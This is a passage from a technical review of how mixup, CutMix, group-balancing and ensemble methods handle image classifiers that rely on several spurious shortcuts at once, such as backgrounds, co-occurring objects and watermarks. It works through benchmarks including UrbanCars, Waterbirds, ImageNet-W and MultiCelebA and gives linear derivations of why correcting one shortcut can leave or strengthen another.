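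Their method, OA-CutMix, leaves the mixed image unchanged and sets the label by visible object area. Averaged over six combinations of dataset and ResNet, accuracy was 76.3% with OA-CutMix and 75.3% with CutMix. The corrected labels no longer reward a network for predicting a class from a patch of that class's usual background, so they might also reduce the background shortcut. This is a guess, because Nauen and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary classification datasets.

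CutMix shrank the object gap on UrbanCars from −11.2 to −4.8, but this is weak evidence that the model recognised cars better. The object gap is measured on groups whose background matches the car, so a model that relies heavily on the background does well on them. The object is also small enough for a CutMix patch to miss or cover it entirely, so it doesn't reliably predict a label based on patch area.

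The same harm appeared when Li and colleagues tested CutMix on Waterbirds, where the background is the only labelled shortcut:

| Training | Average over four equal groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.2% | 73.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.05 | 87.8% | 75.7% |
| Cutout | 88.6% | 74.9% |
| CutMix, α = 1 | 74.5% | 47.4% |

Mixup did slightly better than ERM here, but worse than ERM in the experiments by Yao and colleagues. At α = 0.05, one image carries more than 90% of the weight in about 90% of draws, so most blends are nearly ordinary photographs. Heavy blending may explain the worse result in the earlier experiments, although the two teams' training settings also differed in other ways.

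### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that ImageNet contains by accident. They found one in the class "carton", where many training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the validation images in that class have the watermark. Networks trained on ImageNet learned to use it to predict "carton".

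To measure how much models rely on watermarks, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, a watermark gap of −26.7 points. Its accuracy on pictures of cartons rose by 40 points, an increase they call the carton gap. A model that did not use the watermark would have a carton gap near zero.

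The size of the watermark gap depends on the watermark's text. Li and colleagues chose the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times, partly because it had the largest effect. Six other texts, in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, English and Arabic, lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 12.3 points.

Existing test sets cover two more shortcuts, texture and background. Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in other visual styles, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, so a model that relies on texture does badly on both. ImageNet-9 tests reliance on the background by comparing accuracy when objects appear on backgrounds from their own class with accuracy when the backgrounds come from random classes.

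### Retraining the last layer or the whole network

Li and colleagues tested the augmentations on ImageNet in two ways. First, they took a ResNet-50 trained with ERM and retrained only its last layer with each augmentation. Second, they evaluated networks whose layers had all been trained with the augmentation. A positive carton gap indicates reliance on the watermark. For the other measures, a more negative number is worse.

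| Layers trained | Method | Watermark | Carton | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | ERM | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −56.2 | −5.19 |
| Last only | Mixup | −24.9 | +34 | −68.2 | −55.8 | −5.60 |
| Last only | CutMix | −25.8 | +32 | −69.3 | −56.4 | −5.65 |
| Last only | Cutout | −25.1 | +32 | −69.4 | −55.9 | −5.35 |
| Last only | AugMix | −23.4 | +38 | −68.5 | −54.9 | −5.85 |
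| All | ERM | −26.7 | +40 | −69.0 | −56.0 | −5.53 |
| All | Mixup | −18.6 | +38 | −66.8 | −53.0 | −5.06 |
| All | CutMix | −14.8 | +22 | −72.9 | −58.5 | −6.25 |
| All | Cutout | −18.0 | +32 | −70.0 | −57.3 | −5.90 |
| All | AugMix | −16.8 | +36 | −66.4 | −51.8 | −6.42 |

When only the last layer was trained, Mixup slightly worsened the carton and background gaps and slightly improved the other three. Li and colleagues count this as amplifying two shortcuts, but the evidence is weak. The carton class has only 50 validation images, so its four-point change amounts to two images, and the background gap grew by only 0.4 points.

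This set-up also limits Mixup because the features are fixed, as they were for the linear classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained. Mixup can change the weight given to the features that detect the watermark, but not the features themselves. In the networks whose layers were all trained, Mixup improved on ERM in all five tests.

The largest improvement, from −26.7 to −18.6 on the watermark gap, probably overstates how much the network stopped using the shortcut. The watermark raised the ERM model's average probability for "carton" by only 7.6 points, so most of the lost accuracy probably comes from other wrong answers. Lettering across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object, and Mixup is known to make networks more robust to damaged images, so some of the improvement may come from that robustness. The narrower measures give mixed evidence. The average increase in the probability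 of "carton" fell by more than half, to 3.4 points, but the carton gap shrank only from 40 to 38, a difference of one image.

The paper also reports watermark gaps inconsistently. A second set of results gives Mixup a watermark gap of −12.3 and CutMix one of −19.5, with the same carton gaps and nearly the same ImageNet accuracies as the first. Mixup does better than ERM on the watermark gap in both sets, but whether it does better than CutMix depends on which set is correct.

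CutMix again did worst where we would expect. Trained throughout, it had a smaller carton gap than any other method in the table but a larger background gap than ERM. Its texture gaps also grew, partly because it scored higher on ordinary ImageNet (78.6%, against 76.1% for ERM), which widens the gap even if accuracy on the altered images stays the same. On Stylized ImageNet, CutMix scored 5.7% and ERM 7.1%, so only 1.4 points of the 3.8-point difference in their gaps reflect worse performance there.

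Each of these ImageNet tests changes the watermark, the texture or the background on its own, so none has an equivalent of the joint gap. On UrbanCars, the worst failures appeared only when two attributes were misleading at the same time.

### Later tests of mixing with several shortcuts

Most later work on multiple shortcuts uses these or similar datasets but does not test a mixing method. An exception is *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which includes CutMix in its tests of a method that generates images of rare combinations. It reports averages over three runs on two test splits, one with balanced classes and one that is out of distribution.

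| Dataset and split | Baseline | CutMix | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, class-balanced | 73.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| UrbanCars, out of distribution | 40.5% | 39.3% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds, class-balanced | 67.1% | 67.9% | 73.7% |
| Waterbirds, out of distribution | 44.9% | 45.6% | 60.2% |

CutMix made almost no difference here, whereas in the experiments by Li and colleagues it lowered the average over equally weighted UrbanCars groups by about 11 points, from 74% to 63%. The explanation for CutMix's background reliance seems sound, but the size of the effect may depend heavily on the training procedure. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report separate gaps for background and object, so CutMix could have increased reliance on one shortcut and reduced it on the other without changing the average much. RandAugment, which randomly distorts single images, helped more than CutMix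 on both datasets.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) ran new experiments on UrbanCars with seven existing methods, none of which uses mixup. The paper also introduces Waterbirds-2S, which would suit testing mixup with two shortcuts. This dataset adds a watermark to Waterbirds images. In training, the background matches the bird in 95% of images and the watermark matches it in 90%. An ERM model scored 98.9% on data like the training set and 66.5% on the worst group.

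Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of dogs in different places, tests a slightly different problem. In its "many-to-many" version, several breeds appear with several backgrounds in training and with different ones at test time. Because all the shortcuts are backgrounds, the dataset cannot show whether a method that makes a model rely less on one kind of attribute makes it rely more on another. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) used Spawrious in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* to compare methods that change the loss, and deliberately left out data augmentation.

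Scores from different papers are also hard to combine. On the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, Medina and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 54.9% for ERM and Alavi reported 34.1%, although both started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This 21-point difference for the same method is more than twice Mixup's improvement on the hardest UrbanCars groups, so a new test of mixup would need its own ERM baseline.

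Two studies use CelebA with additional attributes. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines seven of them, including gender, age and heavy makeup, as possible shortcuts for hair colour. It treats each attribute separately, so it does not measure accuracy when two mislead the model together, and it compares no mixup methods. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* includes the mixup method LISA in a test where people in the minority group never wear eyeglasses in the training data and always wear them in the test data. This tests whether a method can handle a change within a rare group, not whether it can handle two attributes that both predict the label.

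The background, object and joint gaps for ordinary Mixup on UrbanCars therefore still appear to come from a single set of experiments that used one architecture and one value of α.

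## Why does correcting one spurious attribute leave or strengthen another?

Selective mixup breaks the link between the label and the attribute used to choose the pairs, but not the links between the label and other attributes. In UrbanCars, two urban cars chosen for their different backgrounds would still usually have the same kind of object beside them. A model trained on such pairs loses the background as a clue and can rely more on the object. The two-valued example shows how this happens, and UrbanCars results follow a similar pattern for methods that have labels for only one shortcut.

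### Two attributes in the two-valued example

This is a derivation, not an experiment, and it uses the earlier version of the linear model, with a background a, an object b and a core feature c whose correlations with the label y are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. It assumes that only a is labelled and that λ is uniform between 0 and 1, so λ² + (1 − λ)² averages 2/3 and (2λ − 1)² averages 1/3.

Under the same-class rule, a pair consists of (a, b₁, y) and (−a, b₂, y). Mixing removes the correlation between a and the label, as it did with one attribute. The blended object is λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂, which still averages 0.9y, so its covariance with the label stays at 0.9. Its variance within a class, however, falls from 0.19 to 0.19 × 2/3 = 0.127, because averaging dilutes the exceptions. Before mixing, 5% of images have the wrong object. Afterwards, only 0.25% of blends have two wrong objects, while 9.5% have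 one wrong and one right. The total variance is 0.81 + 0.127 = 0.937, so the correlation between b and the label *rises* to

0.9 / √0.937 = 0.93.

Under the other rule, the pair shares a and has opposite labels, so the mixed label is (2λ − 1)y, with variance 1/3. The covariance between b and the label is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30, and the variance of b is 0.81/3 + 0.127 = 0.397. The correlation is

0.30 / √(0.333 × 0.397) = 0.83.

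With α = 2, as in LISA, the two correlations are 0.94 and 0.77.

The table adds the least-squares predictions from all three features.

| Training data | Correlation of a | Correlation of b | Correlation of c | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ERM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20c + 0.42a + 0.42b |
| Selected pairs, not mixed | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.32c + 0.67b |
| Same class, different a, mixed | 0 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.33c + 0.71b |
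| Same a, different class, mixed | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.28c + 0.59b |

Mixing changes the correlations of b and c in the same direction, so the small changes in b's correlation matter less than they seem to. In all three corrected versions, b has about 2.1 times the weight of c, so the prediction always follows b. The unmixed version makes the same prediction as ERM did in the one-attribute example, with b in place of a. Correcting the background removes one of the two shortcuts but leaves the other in place.

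| Attributes that conflict with the label | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy after correcting a |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
| a only | 90% | 100% |
| b only | 90% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Under ERM, a correct a could offset a misleading b. Once a has no weight, nothing does.

### When the attributes go wrong together

So far, a and b have been independent within each class. Let ρ be their correlation within a class. On pairs chosen for a, with the same-class rule, the covariance between b and the label becomes

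0.9 × (1 − ρ).

Pairing by a brings in more images with an unusual background. If those images also tend to have an unusual object, the pairing partly corrects the object shortcut too. Even a weak correlation between the two attributes has this effect. At ρ = 0.2, 24% of the images with a conflicting background also have a conflicting object, compared with 5% under independence. At this correlation, the prediction without mixing is 0.56c + 0.41b − 0.08a, which always follows c, so accuracy is 90% in every group. At ρ = 1 the two attributes are identical, so correcting one completely corrects the other.

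The opposite case, in which the two kinds of exception never occur in the same image, makes less difference. ρ is then about −0.05, and the covariance rises only to 0.95.

Two shortcuts that come from the same hospital, such as its scanner and its abbreviations, would probably fail together, so labelling the hospital could correct for both. In UrbanCars, background and object are independent within each class by design, so balancing one does not balance the other.

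### UrbanCars with labels for one shortcut

Li and colleagues gave GroupDRO and three other methods labels for only one of the two shortcuts in UrbanCars and measured the effect on both. Of the other three methods, subsampling discards images until all labelled groups are the same size, Domain Independent training uses a separate classifier for each domain on top of shared features, and DFR retrains only the last layer of an ERM network on a balanced subsample.

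| Labels used | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ERM | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Domain Independent | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
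| Object | ERM | 97.6% | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Domain Independent | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

In all eight tests, the gap for the labelled shortcut shrank or disappeared and the gap for the other shortcut grew. Subsampling produced the largest increases. It more than tripled the object gap when it used background labels, and nearly quadrupled the background gap when it used object labels.

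The subsampling results closely match the derivation. After subsampling on background labels, accuracy was 56.2% when only the object conflicted with the car and 56.8% when both attributes did, so the background had almost no effect and nearly all the remaining failures came from the object. After subsampling on object labels, accuracy was 32.9% when only the background conflicted and 30.7% when both did. The linear model scores 0% in these groups, so the network had learned more about the cars than the linear model could.

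The joint gaps shrank in every test, so a larger single gap doesn't mean the model became worse overall. We can use the reported gaps to calculate average accuracy, with the four combinations weighted equally. Subsampling on background labels left this average almost unchanged, at about 75%. Subsampling on object labels lowered it from 74% to 64%, because the model then depended on the background, the stronger of the two shortcuts.

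ERM appears twice because Li and colleagues chose the best epoch using whichever labels were available. The choice of labels barely affected ERM but could have mattered more for the other methods, since a validation score that doesn't account for the object can't penalise a model for relying on it.

### How far the results apply to selective mixup

These methods don't include selective mixup, but subsampling closely approximates its effect on sampling. Because the two UrbanCars classes are the same size, subsampling on background labels gives every combination of class and background an equal share of the training data, as do both of LISA's pairing rules. If resampling explains the whole benefit of selective mixup on UrbanCars, as Teney and colleagues concluded for Waterbirds, selective mixup with background labels should also increase reliance on the object.

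The evidence is indirect. Selective mixup might do less damage than subsampling for two reasons, though only a direct test could settle this. First, mixing might help the network learn better features of the cars, as same-class mixing seemed to do on the Yearbook portraits. Second, selective mixup can use all 8,000 training images, while subsampling on one label keeps only 800, and a network trained on so few may rely on whichever shortcut remains. GroupDRO used the full training set, and its gaps for the unlabelled shortcut were smaller than those of subsampling (−26.9 against −36.4, and −31.4 against −60.2).

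Image editing can have the same side effect. Li and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture. Its texture gap on Stylized ImageNet shrank from −69.0 to −4.3, but its carton gap grew from 40 to 52 points, or six more of the 50 carton images. Repainting keeps the outlines of the Chinese characters in the watermark and sometimes makes them stand out more. Alavi cites earlier theory in which a model that is invariant to a *complete* set of edits depends only on the core feature. Repainting is not a complete set because it leaves the watermark in place, just as pairing by background leaves the object in place.

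### Running out of partners

If we have labels for both attributes, we could require partners to differ in both. Each blend would then contain opposite backgrounds and opposite objects, and both correlations would cancel. Such partners are hard to find, because only 10 UrbanCars images per class have both a conflicting background and a conflicting object.

Each of the 3,610 typical images, in which both attributes match the car, can only be paired with one of those 10 images, so each of the 10 is used as a partner about 361 times per epoch. If partners only had to differ in background, 3,800 images would share 200 partners, and each partner would be used about 19 times. Because partners must differ in both attributes, about 90% of all pairs include one of the same 10 images.

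Mixing makes each blend look different, but it can't create new cars. The network could learn to recognise ten particular cars per class instead of learning what distinguishes urban cars from country cars. Subsampling gives some idea of how much having so few cars could hurt accuracy. With labels for both shortcuts, it cut each of the eight groups to ten images, leaving 80 in total. The joint gap shrank to −6.3, but in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%. Selective mixup would face a less harsh test because it would still use the other 7,920 images.

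Each additional attribute makes the shortage much worse. With k independent attributes that each match the label in 95% of images, the expected number of images per class in which all of them conflict is

4,000 × 0.05ᵏ.

The expected number of suitable partner images per class is 10 with two attributes, but a third attribute of this kind would reduce it to 0.5, so many datasets of this size would contain none. With three attributes, a team would need 80,000 images per class to expect ten.

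### The order in which a network learns shortcuts

Methods that infer the minority group from a model's errors do not need group labels, but the errors may reveal only one of the shortcuts. Li and colleagues tracked this by comparing an ERM network's "urban" and "country" predictions with the labels of the car, the background and the object on the balanced validation set. Agreement of 50% means the predictions are unrelated to that label.

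| After epoch | Agreement with background | Agreement with object | Agreement with car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6% | 60.6% | 55.2% |
| 2 | about 71% | about 71% | 63.4% |

After one epoch, the network relied mainly on the background. After the second, its reliance on the background had fallen and its reliance on the object had risen, so that the two were about equal.

Li and colleagues then tested JTT and EIIL, training the first model in each method for one or two epochs. For JTT, they repeated each training example that the first model misclassified 100 times. EIIL uses the first model to divide the training data into groups, then applies GroupDRO to them.

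| Method | Epochs for the first model | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| JTT | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

When the first model was trained for one epoch, both methods made the final model rely less on the background and more on the object. Training the first model for a second epoch reversed this pattern and changed which shortcut the final model used more.

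According to Li and colleagues, the first model's errors reveal the background after one epoch and the object after two. Their explanation fits the first epoch well but the second less well, because the agreement scores for background and object were then nearly equal, and the errors of a model that relied equally on both should have revealed both. This mismatch could arise because the agreement scores come from balanced validation images, whereas JTT and EIIL use the model's behaviour on the training images.

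In the two-valued example, if the first model follows *a*, it misclassifies exactly the images in which *a* conflicts with the label. Upweighting those images changes how well *a* predicts the label but not how well *b* or *c* does, so *b* still has 2.1 times the weight of *c*. A wide range of image weights gave 90% accuracy in every group when there was one spurious attribute, but no image weight does so when there are two.

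Adding a second biased network to LfF did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tried this in the hope that each network would find a different shortcut, but all three gaps were slightly larger than ERM's, at −15.6, −12.7 and −71.2.

A similar sequence may occur on Waterbirds, which is usually treated as a dataset with one shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a network that began by predicting "landbird" for every image, which is right for about 78% of them. Selecting images by the network's errors at this stage would pick out every waterbird, including those on water. The background had more influence on the later predictions. The paper lists as a limitation that its measure of how easily a network learns a given label can miss a shortcut learned after another one.

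Better timing can't remove another limit. Alavi cites a result that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature is stable. Without further information or assumptions, the shortcut can't be identified from any pattern of errors on those data.

### Would averaging over epochs help UMIX?

UMIX weights each example by how often the first model misclassifies it over a window of epochs, which could help if the network uses different shortcuts at different times. Suppose the first model in the two-valued example follows attribute a for half the window and attribute b for the other half. An image with one conflicting attribute then has an error rate of 0.5, and an image with two has an error rate of 1. Without mixing, weighted least squares follows the core feature for any η above about 9, and accuracy is 90% in every group.

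However, the window has to cover both stages. If it starts after the model has learned to combine a and b, it captures only the combined model's errors, which occur on 1.2% of images. Both attributes conflict with the label in 0.25% of images, while in the other 0.95%, a and b disagree and the *core feature* is misleading. About four-fifths of the extra weight would then go to images that make the core feature look unreliable. At η = 80, the setting UMIX used on Waterbirds, the prediction becomes 0.34a + 0.34b − 0.09c. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10% on images with one conflicting attribute and remains at 0% on images with two.

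Han and colleagues skip the start of training when they apply UMIX to Waterbirds because early predictions are inaccurate. On UrbanCars, however, the two shortcuts are easiest to tell apart in those early epochs. JTT with a first model trained for 40, 50 or 60 epochs changed none of the three gaps by more than 1.3 points, so late errors seem to contain little useful information about either shortcut. A window over the first few epochs, like the one UMIX used on CelebA, would be more likely to catch both.

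This is a prediction based on a linear example and on results for a different method. Han and colleagues did not report separate gaps for two shortcuts, and Li and colleagues did not include UMIX in their comparison.

### Several attributes in one domain label

LISA's pairing rules use a single domain label for each example. One way to handle several attributes is to give every combination its own label, so UrbanCars would have four domains, such as "urban background, country object". This creates a different problem for each of the two rules.

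The same-domain rule pairs an urban car with a country car that has the same background and object. This cancels both correlations, but each typical image again has only ten possible partners.

The same-class rule accepts a partner from any other domain, so a typical image has 390 possible partners. But 380 of those conflict in only one attribute. In about 97% of all pairs, a typical image meets one with a single conflict, and the blend still leans towards the usual attributes of its class. With λ drawn as in LISA, least squares gives

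0.48c + 0.51a + 0.51b,

which is always wrong when both attributes conflict with the label. If we train on the same pairs without mixing them, the prediction is 0.61c + 0.24a + 0.24b, which follows the core feature and is right 90% of the time in every group. In this example, mixing undoes the benefit of resampling. The mixed attributes vary so little within each class that the linear model treats them as reliable clues.

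CivilComments raises a further problem because its identities can overlap. A comment about Muslim women mentions two of the eight identities that serve as LISA's domains, but a domain label can record only one. If the label is "Muslim", the program could pair the comment with one labelled "female" that also mentions Muslims, although the pair is supposed to differ in identity. Like the unlabelled object in UrbanCars, the mention of women in the first comment doesn't affect the pairing. The difference is that identities probably co-occur more in some comments than in others, so correcting one might partly correct another.

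Recording every combination would require 2⁸ = 256 domains, or 512 groups once we separate toxic from non-toxic comments. The training set has 269,038 comments, an average of about 525 per group, but many combinations must be rare or absent.

Even without overlaps, the same-class rule does little to balance eight domains. Suppose one identity accounts for 30% of toxic comments and the other seven for 10% each, while all eight are equally common among non-toxic comments. The first identity is 17.5 percentage points more common among toxic comments than among non-toxic ones. Pairing each comment with a random comment of the same class from another domain reduces this difference only to 14.2 points. Drawing a batch from every group at each step, as Yao and colleagues did, balances the labelled identities more directly but does not balance a second identity that the label omits.

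LISA's higher worst-group accuracy on CivilComments doesn't show whether the model came to rely more on some other identity, or how it treats comments that mention two identities. Tan and colleagues' version of the task allows a simpler test, because they labelled only whether a comment mentions Black people. Measuring accuracy separately for the other seven identities, before and after applying LISA, would show whether correcting one attribute had made the model rely more on the others.

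## Which methods handle several shortcuts better, and can mixup be adapted?

When both shortcuts in UrbanCars are labelled, several methods can correct them together. One of these, LISA, does about as well as upweighting, but two methods built for several shortcuts do better on the hardest images. Without labels for every image, a method needs other information, such as a list of the kinds of shortcut to expect.

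### Labels for both shortcuts

Li and colleagues gave GroupDRO, Domain Independent training, subsampling and DFR both background and object labels. *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) added upsampling, upweighting, LISA and its own method. It applied LISA's pairing rules to both attributes at once, so a partner from the same class had to differ in both background and object, and a partner from the other class had to match in both.

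| Method, with both labels | In-distribution accuracy | Joint gap | Accuracy when both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no labels) | 97.6% | −69.2 | 28.4% |
| DFR | 89.7% | −45.2 | 44.5% |
| Subsampling | 71.1% | −6.3 | 64.8% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | −16.4 | 75.2% |
| Upsampling | 92.8% | −16.8 | 76.0% |
| Upweighting | 93.4% | −13.4 | 80.0% |
| LISA | 94.6% | −13.8 | 80.8% |
| Multi-objective method | 91.8% | −4.2 | 87.6% |
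| Domain Independent | 89.0% | +0.4 | 89.4% |

Every method beat ERM when both attributes conflicted with the car, but lost in-distribution accuracy. Subsampling's small joint gap is misleading because it does badly on all groups.

The LISA experiment tests selective mixup directly, which the one-label experiments did not. Although the strict rule forces most images to share ten possible partners, LISA did 16 points better than subsampling on the hardest cars and had the highest in-distribution accuracy of the corrected models. But upweighting, which mixes nothing, came within 0.8 points of LISA, a difference of one or two images on a test set this small. As with a single shortcut, most of the benefit seems to come from balancing the groups.

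Domain Independent training did best on the hardest images. When given both background and object labels, it uses four classifiers, one for each combination. Background and object don't vary within a combination, so they can't help a classifier tell the cars apart. Kim and colleagues left this method out because they compared only methods with the same network structure, so their own method's lead on UrbanCars is only over methods with that structure.

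### Balancing the losses of the groups

Kim and colleagues divide the training data by whether each attribute agrees with the label. Two attributes give four groups: both agree, only the first agrees, only the second agrees, or neither agrees. Each group contains every class, unlike the groups that GroupDRO uses. Relying on a shortcut therefore lowers the loss in some groups and raises it in others, and Kim and colleagues treat this conflict as a sign of bias.

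The network minimises a weighted sum of the group losses, Σ sₙLₙ, where the weights sₙ are positive and add up to 1. After every few steps (ten on UrbanCars), the method also adjusts the weights to reduce

Σ sₙLₙ + λ‖Σ sₙ∇Lₙ‖².

Here λ is a multiplier that grows during training and is unrelated to the mixing coefficient. The second term is smallest when the groups' weighted gradients cancel. For example, if one group's gradient for some parameter is +2 and another's is −1, weights of ⅓ and ⅔ make the sum zero, so the group with the smaller gradient gets the larger weight.

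GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with a high training loss. A network that repeatedly sees a tiny group soon memorises it, so the group's training loss and gradients become small while its test error stays high. GroupDRO then lowers the group's weight, even though the network still needs to improve on it. Kim and colleagues observed this during training.

They also built MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA in which the label is whether a person has high cheekbones. In training, most people with high cheekbones are young women and most people without them are old men. Only 150 of about 67,000 images go against both the gender and the age pattern. The table breaks down accuracy by which of these attributes conflict with the label.

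| Method | Neither | Age only | Gender only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0 ± 1.8% |
| LfF (no labels) | 79.8% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 71.5 ± 3.3% |
| GroupDRO | 81.2% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6 ± 0.4% |
| Upsampling | 79.8% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 75.6 ± 1.2% |
| LISA | 82.8% | 83.2% | 79.8% | 77.6 ± 2.6% |
| Subsampling | 77.1% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 78.0 ± 1.2% |
| Upweighting | 79.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7 ± 3.6% |
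| Multi-objective method | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6 ± 1.0% |

LISA averages 80.9% over the four columns, second to the multi-objective method's 82.9%. It does three to six points worse when gender conflicts, so it still relies partly on gender. In the last column, its differences from upweighting and subsampling are within the variation between runs. The comparison does not include ordinary mixup.

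LfF did surprisingly well without labels, but it barely reduced the joint gap on UrbanCars. Success on one dataset with two shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

An ablation supports the gradient term but not the loss term. Fixed equal weights gave an average of 79.2%. Adjusting the weights by the loss term alone lowered this to 77.3%, while adjusting them by the gradient term alone raised it to 82.3%, within a point of the full method.

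The same paper also tests a third attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. The models had labels for gender and age only. When all three attributes conflicted with the label, LISA's accuracy was 63.1%, upweighting's was 63.4% and the multi-objective method's was 70.0%. These are 12 to 16 points below the scores for conflicts in gender and age, so all three models still relied on the unlabelled attribute. We can't tell whether they relied on it more than ERM did, because ERM's accuracy was already 19.0% and could not fall much further (it dropped to 11.1%).

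Adding smiling as a fourth attribute lowered the multi-objective method to 43.1% and GroupDRO to 29.6%. But smiling lifts the cheeks, so it may be part of what the "high cheekbones" label records rather than a purely spurious attribute.

### Last Layer Ensemble

Labelling two attributes in every image is expensive, and ImageNet has no such labels. Li and colleagues therefore designed Last Layer Ensemble for teams that know which types of shortcut to expect but not which images contain them. The method needs a way to alter each type of shortcut. On UrbanCars, it swaps backgrounds or objects between the two classes. On ImageNet, it adds watermarks, repaints textures or replaces backgrounds.

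1. For each type of shortcut, create altered training images. Keep the original images as a further set.
2. Pass all the images through one shared feature extractor.
3. Train a separate last layer on each set, so that no classifier has to learn from two kinds of alteration.
4. Train another last layer, the shift classifier, to predict which alteration an image has undergone. Its training signal does not reach the feature extractor, which might otherwise learn to represent the shortcuts.
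5. At test time, combine the scores of the separate classifiers, giving more weight to those whose alteration the shift classifier considers likely.

The separate layers keep the alterations from interfering with each other, as repainting does when it makes a watermark stand out.

On UrbanCars, the background gap was −2.1, the object gap −2.7 and the joint gap −5.9. In-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, less than a point below ERM and higher than any result in the table of methods with both labels. A model can therefore stop relying on both shortcuts with little loss of accuracy if it has enough varied examples. Li and colleagues also tested CF+F Aug, another augmentation method, which removed the object gap (+0.4) but left a background gap of −16.0.

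The ablation used ImageNet, with only the last layers trained.

| Version | Watermark | Carton | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −56.2 | −5.19 |
| One last layer for all images | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −52.6 | −5.08 |
| Separate layers, equal weights | −17.8 | +36 | −66.5 | −53.6 | −4.81 |
| Full method | −6.2 | +10 | −61.2 | −54.9 | −3.82 |

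Averaging the separate layers equally gave a worse carton gap than ERM because most of those layers had never trained on added watermarks. The shift classifier fixes this by giving more weight to the layer that had. But a single last layer brings most of the watermark improvement, so the augmented images probably contribute more to the gain than the ensemble does.

The tests also closely resemble the training. The method is trained and tested on images with added watermarks, and it swaps backgrounds in a dataset made by pasting cars onto backgrounds. Kim and colleagues object that the method imitates how the synthetic biases were created. It would be harder to apply to MultiCelebA, where it is difficult to change a person's age without changing their cheekbones.

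### Why removing an unknown shortcut takes an assumption

A method that didn't need a list of shortcuts would be better, but Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some assumption about them. For example, suppose two features, u and v, each match the label in 95% of training examples, and their errors are unrelated. Without a further assumption, the training data can't show which of them is the shortcut.

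Suppose two worlds have identical training data but different core features. In the first, u is the core feature, and at test time u still matches the label in 95% of cases while v drops to 50%. In the second, v is the core feature and u drops to 50%. Any training method therefore produces the same model in both worlds.

Now take the test examples where u and v disagree. If the model follows u on a share q of them, its accuracy is

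0.05 + 0.9q in the first world, and 0.95 − 0.9q in the second.

These add up to 100% for every q, so averaged over the two worlds, the method does no better than a coin toss. More training data would not help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

To tell a shortcut from a feature it should use, a method needs extra information or an assumption about how the two differ. LISA uses labels, and Last Layer Ensemble uses a list of shortcut types. JTT and SelecMix assume that the network learns the shortcut first. Each newer method is worth checking for what it assumes and whether that assumption still holds when there are two shortcuts.

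### Similarity in place of labels

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, assume that two images from different classes probably share a shortcut if a pretrained model gives them very similar embeddings. They use embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and leave CLIP unchanged.

On UrbanCars, the assumption holds well. Of all pairs of an urban and a country car, 18.1% share a background type, an object type or both. Among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% share at least one, and 47.6% share both. These pairs can be chosen without specifying what the shortcuts are or how many there are.

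The method then learns a linear map of the embeddings. One part of the loss pushes the very similar pairs from different classes apart, up to a margin, and another pulls dissimilar images of the same class together. A linear classifier on top makes the predictions. A linear classifier on the original embeddings reached 38.7% accuracy in the worse of the two groups where both attributes conflict, and 81.2% overall. The method raised these to 81.2 ± 0.9% and 90.6%. Removing the pull reduced accuracy in that group to 48.4%, and removing the push reduced it to 6.5%.

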